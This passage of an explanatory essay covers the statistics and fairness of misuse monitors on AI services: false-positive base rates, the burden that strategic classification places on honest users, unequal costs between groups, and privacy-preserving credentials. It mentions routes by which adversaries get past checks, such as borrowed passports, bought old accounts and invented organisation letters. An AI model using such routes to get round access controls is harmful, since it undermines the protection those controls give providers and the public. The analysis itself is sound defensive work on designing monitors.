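At a 1% false positive rate, the 90 correct flags come with 9,999 wrong ones. Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection, since catching all 100 adversaries would raise the share of correct flags only to 1.0%. As a rule of thumb, about half the flags are right when the false positive rate equals the share of accounts that are malicious, which here is 0.01%.

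Rates that low are hard to verify. An evaluator who runs the monitor on 1,000 harmless accounts and sees no false alarms can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 false alarms on this service. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the evaluator needs about 30,000 harmless accounts with no false alarms.

By the same arithmetic, a signal that adversaries can't avoid may be useless on its own. Suppose every attacker has to make the model scan other machines, and 5% of honest accounts also do this for ordinary work. Flagging every account that scans catches all 100 attackers along with 49,995 honest users, so only 0.2% of the flags are correct. MITRE scores precision separately from robustness for this reason.

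Such a signal is still useful for ruling accounts out. Since every attacker has to scan, the provider can set aside the 949,905 accounts that never do. If the attack also requires two other actions, each as common among honest users as scanning, and honest users do the three independently, only about 125 honest accounts will show all three, and 44% of flagged accounts will belong to attackers. In practice more honest accounts would be flagged, since a security tester who does one of these things for a living probably does all three.

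### What honest people pay to pass

Honest users can bear a cost even if the monitor never flags them, because they may have to take extra steps to avoid being flagged. Milli, Miller and colleagues call this the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019). They define it as the average minimum cost of getting accepted, taken over everyone who deserves to be. The average includes people who already pass, whose cost is zero, and people who would give up rather than bear the cost.

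The earlier cut-off example with trust scores shows how the burden grows. Honest users' scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100, and adversaries' from 0 to 50. Raising a score by one point costs 0.5, and access is worth 10.

| Cut-off | Adversaries admitted (of 100) | Average cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 0 | 2 |

At a cut-off of 70, 40% of honest users start below it. They need ten more points on average, which imposes an average burden of 5 on them, or 2 across all honest users. The first ten-point increase in the cut-off stops 20 adversaries and adds 0.5 to the burden across all honest users, while the second stops another 20 and adds 1.5.

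Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict always arises when it takes more effort to look more deserving and none to look less so. Any rule that stays more accurate under gaming than the rule that ignores gaming also places a heavier burden on deserving people. Among the rules worth considering, the best one for the institution is the worst for deserving people. Most earlier research recommended one extreme or the other, but Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should usually choose a rule in between.

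Some universities dropped a standardised test because it cost applicants money and barely improved admissions, and the same reasoning applies to identity checks. A five-minute check that stopped one more of the 100 adversaries would take the honest users in the example above about 83,000 hours in total if they all had to complete it. That might be reasonable to prevent a biological attack, but it would be absurd for spam. Milli and colleagues also suggest raising a threshold gradually, since people take time to learn how to game a new rule.

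The proof assumes that people who change their features don't become more deserving. The burden on honest users is easier to justify when a requirement also prevents harm, as two-factor sign-in may.

### When the proof costs some people more

An average can hide large differences between people. Milli and colleagues distinguish two ways a group can be worse off. Its deserving members may look less deserving to begin with, as when an employer mistakes grammatical errors for carelessness and underrates applicants writing in a second language. They may also find it harder to raise their scores. If raising a score by one point takes one group twice as much effort as another group with the same scores, its burden is twice as high, and the gap between the groups' burdens widens as the cut-off rises. In the trust-score example, that gap is 0.5 at a cut-off of 60 and 2 at a cut-off of 70.

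Milli and colleagues illustrated the first kind of disadvantage with 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. The researchers assumed that raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone. Under that assumption, a higher threshold always widened the gap in burden between the two groups.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) proves that when one rule applies to two groups with different costs for raising their scores, every rule worth considering can wrongly admit people only from the group with lower costs and wrongly exclude people only from the group with higher costs. Suppose that a point costs the first group 0.5 and the second 1. If access is worth 10, the first group can add up to 20 points and the second up to 10. A cut-off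 of 70 would judge the first group perfectly, and a cut-off of 60 would do the same for the second. If the provider has to use one cut-off for everyone and chooses 65, it admits adversaries from the first group who score between 45 and 50 before adding any points, and rejects honest people from the second who score between 50 and 55.

A monitor may be in a worse position, because professional adversaries often need the least money and effort to pass its check. A reseller who handles thousands of accounts has suppliers and experience, while an honest customer goes through the check once.

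This problem is mildest for new users, because they will build up the history they lack over time. A month's wait is a small nuisance to a hobbyist, but it makes the service useless to a small charity dealing with a break-in on its network today.

Someone with no bank account or identity papers may be unable to pass the check at any cost. Even one such honest user makes the social burden infinite, so it is no longer a useful average. A provider should report the share of honest users who cannot pass and the average cost to the rest. The check may also be harder for honest people in this group than for misusers, which is the reverse of what costly signalling requires. A refugee without a passport can't pass it, while a reseller can pay somebody who has one.

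An identity check can put people who need anonymity at risk even if they have valid documents. A journalist's source or someone hiding from a violent partner can easily photograph a passport, but the record could later reach the wrong person through a leak, a court order or a dishonest employee. The provider can reduce that risk by deleting the document after the check, but this makes it harder to recognise a banned user who comes back.

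### Making the burden lighter

Hu and colleagues show that paying part of the cost for disadvantaged people can backfire. In one of their examples, members of the disadvantaged group are qualified if their true score is at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a subsidy, the institution sets its cut-off at about 0.40 and judges them all correctly. When it pays 44% of their costs, it raises the cut-off to about 0.55, because they can now increase their scores further. It then rejects qualified members with true scores between 0.3 and about 0.35, and those who still get in pay more than before, even with the subsidy. Members of the other group are also worse off.

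Part of that loss is good for a monitor, because those who lose out in the other group include unqualified people who used to get in. But the subsidy can also harm honest people in the group that receives it. Hu and colleagues say an institution can avoid this harm by leaving its decisions unchanged when it introduces the subsidy. A provider that starts paying for identity checks should therefore not start requiring more of them.

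Another option is to make a flag less damaging. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A student the monitor flags by mistake loses some answers but keeps their account, which makes a higher false positive rate tolerable. But a real adversary also keeps their account and can go on trying.

Appeals correct some mistakes, but they take a lot of work when most flags are wrong. If half of the 9,999 people in the earlier example appeal and each case takes 15 minutes, reviewers need about 1,250 hours. If all 90 adversaries also appeal and reviewers believe one in five, 18 get their access back. Appeals also help only people who know that the monitor has flagged them and have something new to show, and someone flagged for having no papers will probably have none to send.

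A provider can accept several kinds of proof, such as a passport, a letter from a university, a refundable deposit or a year of ordinary use, so that fewer honest people are shut out. But if a borrowed passport costs adversaries $60, an old account $30 and a letter from an invented organisation $5, the manipulation cost of the whole scheme is only $5. The provider can limit the damage by restricting what people who use the weakest route can do, or by choosing routes that cost adversaries about the same but suit different honest people.

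With privacy-preserving credentials, users can prove that their papers have been checked without giving their name. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, checks someone's papers once and signs a digital token without seeing its contents, a method known as a blind signature. The user later shows the token to the AI provider, which verifies the signature. Even if the issuer and the provider compare records, they can't tell from the token whose it is. The issuer can also limit each person to one token, so that a banned user can't get another.

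The provider gives up some of its ability to link accounts. People can also lend or sell their tokens, as they already rent out their faces for selfie checks, and the provider can't tell who has done so. Refugees and others without identity papers gain nothing unless an issuer such as a charity will vouch for them. Adversaries would then have a reason to deceive or bribe that issuer.
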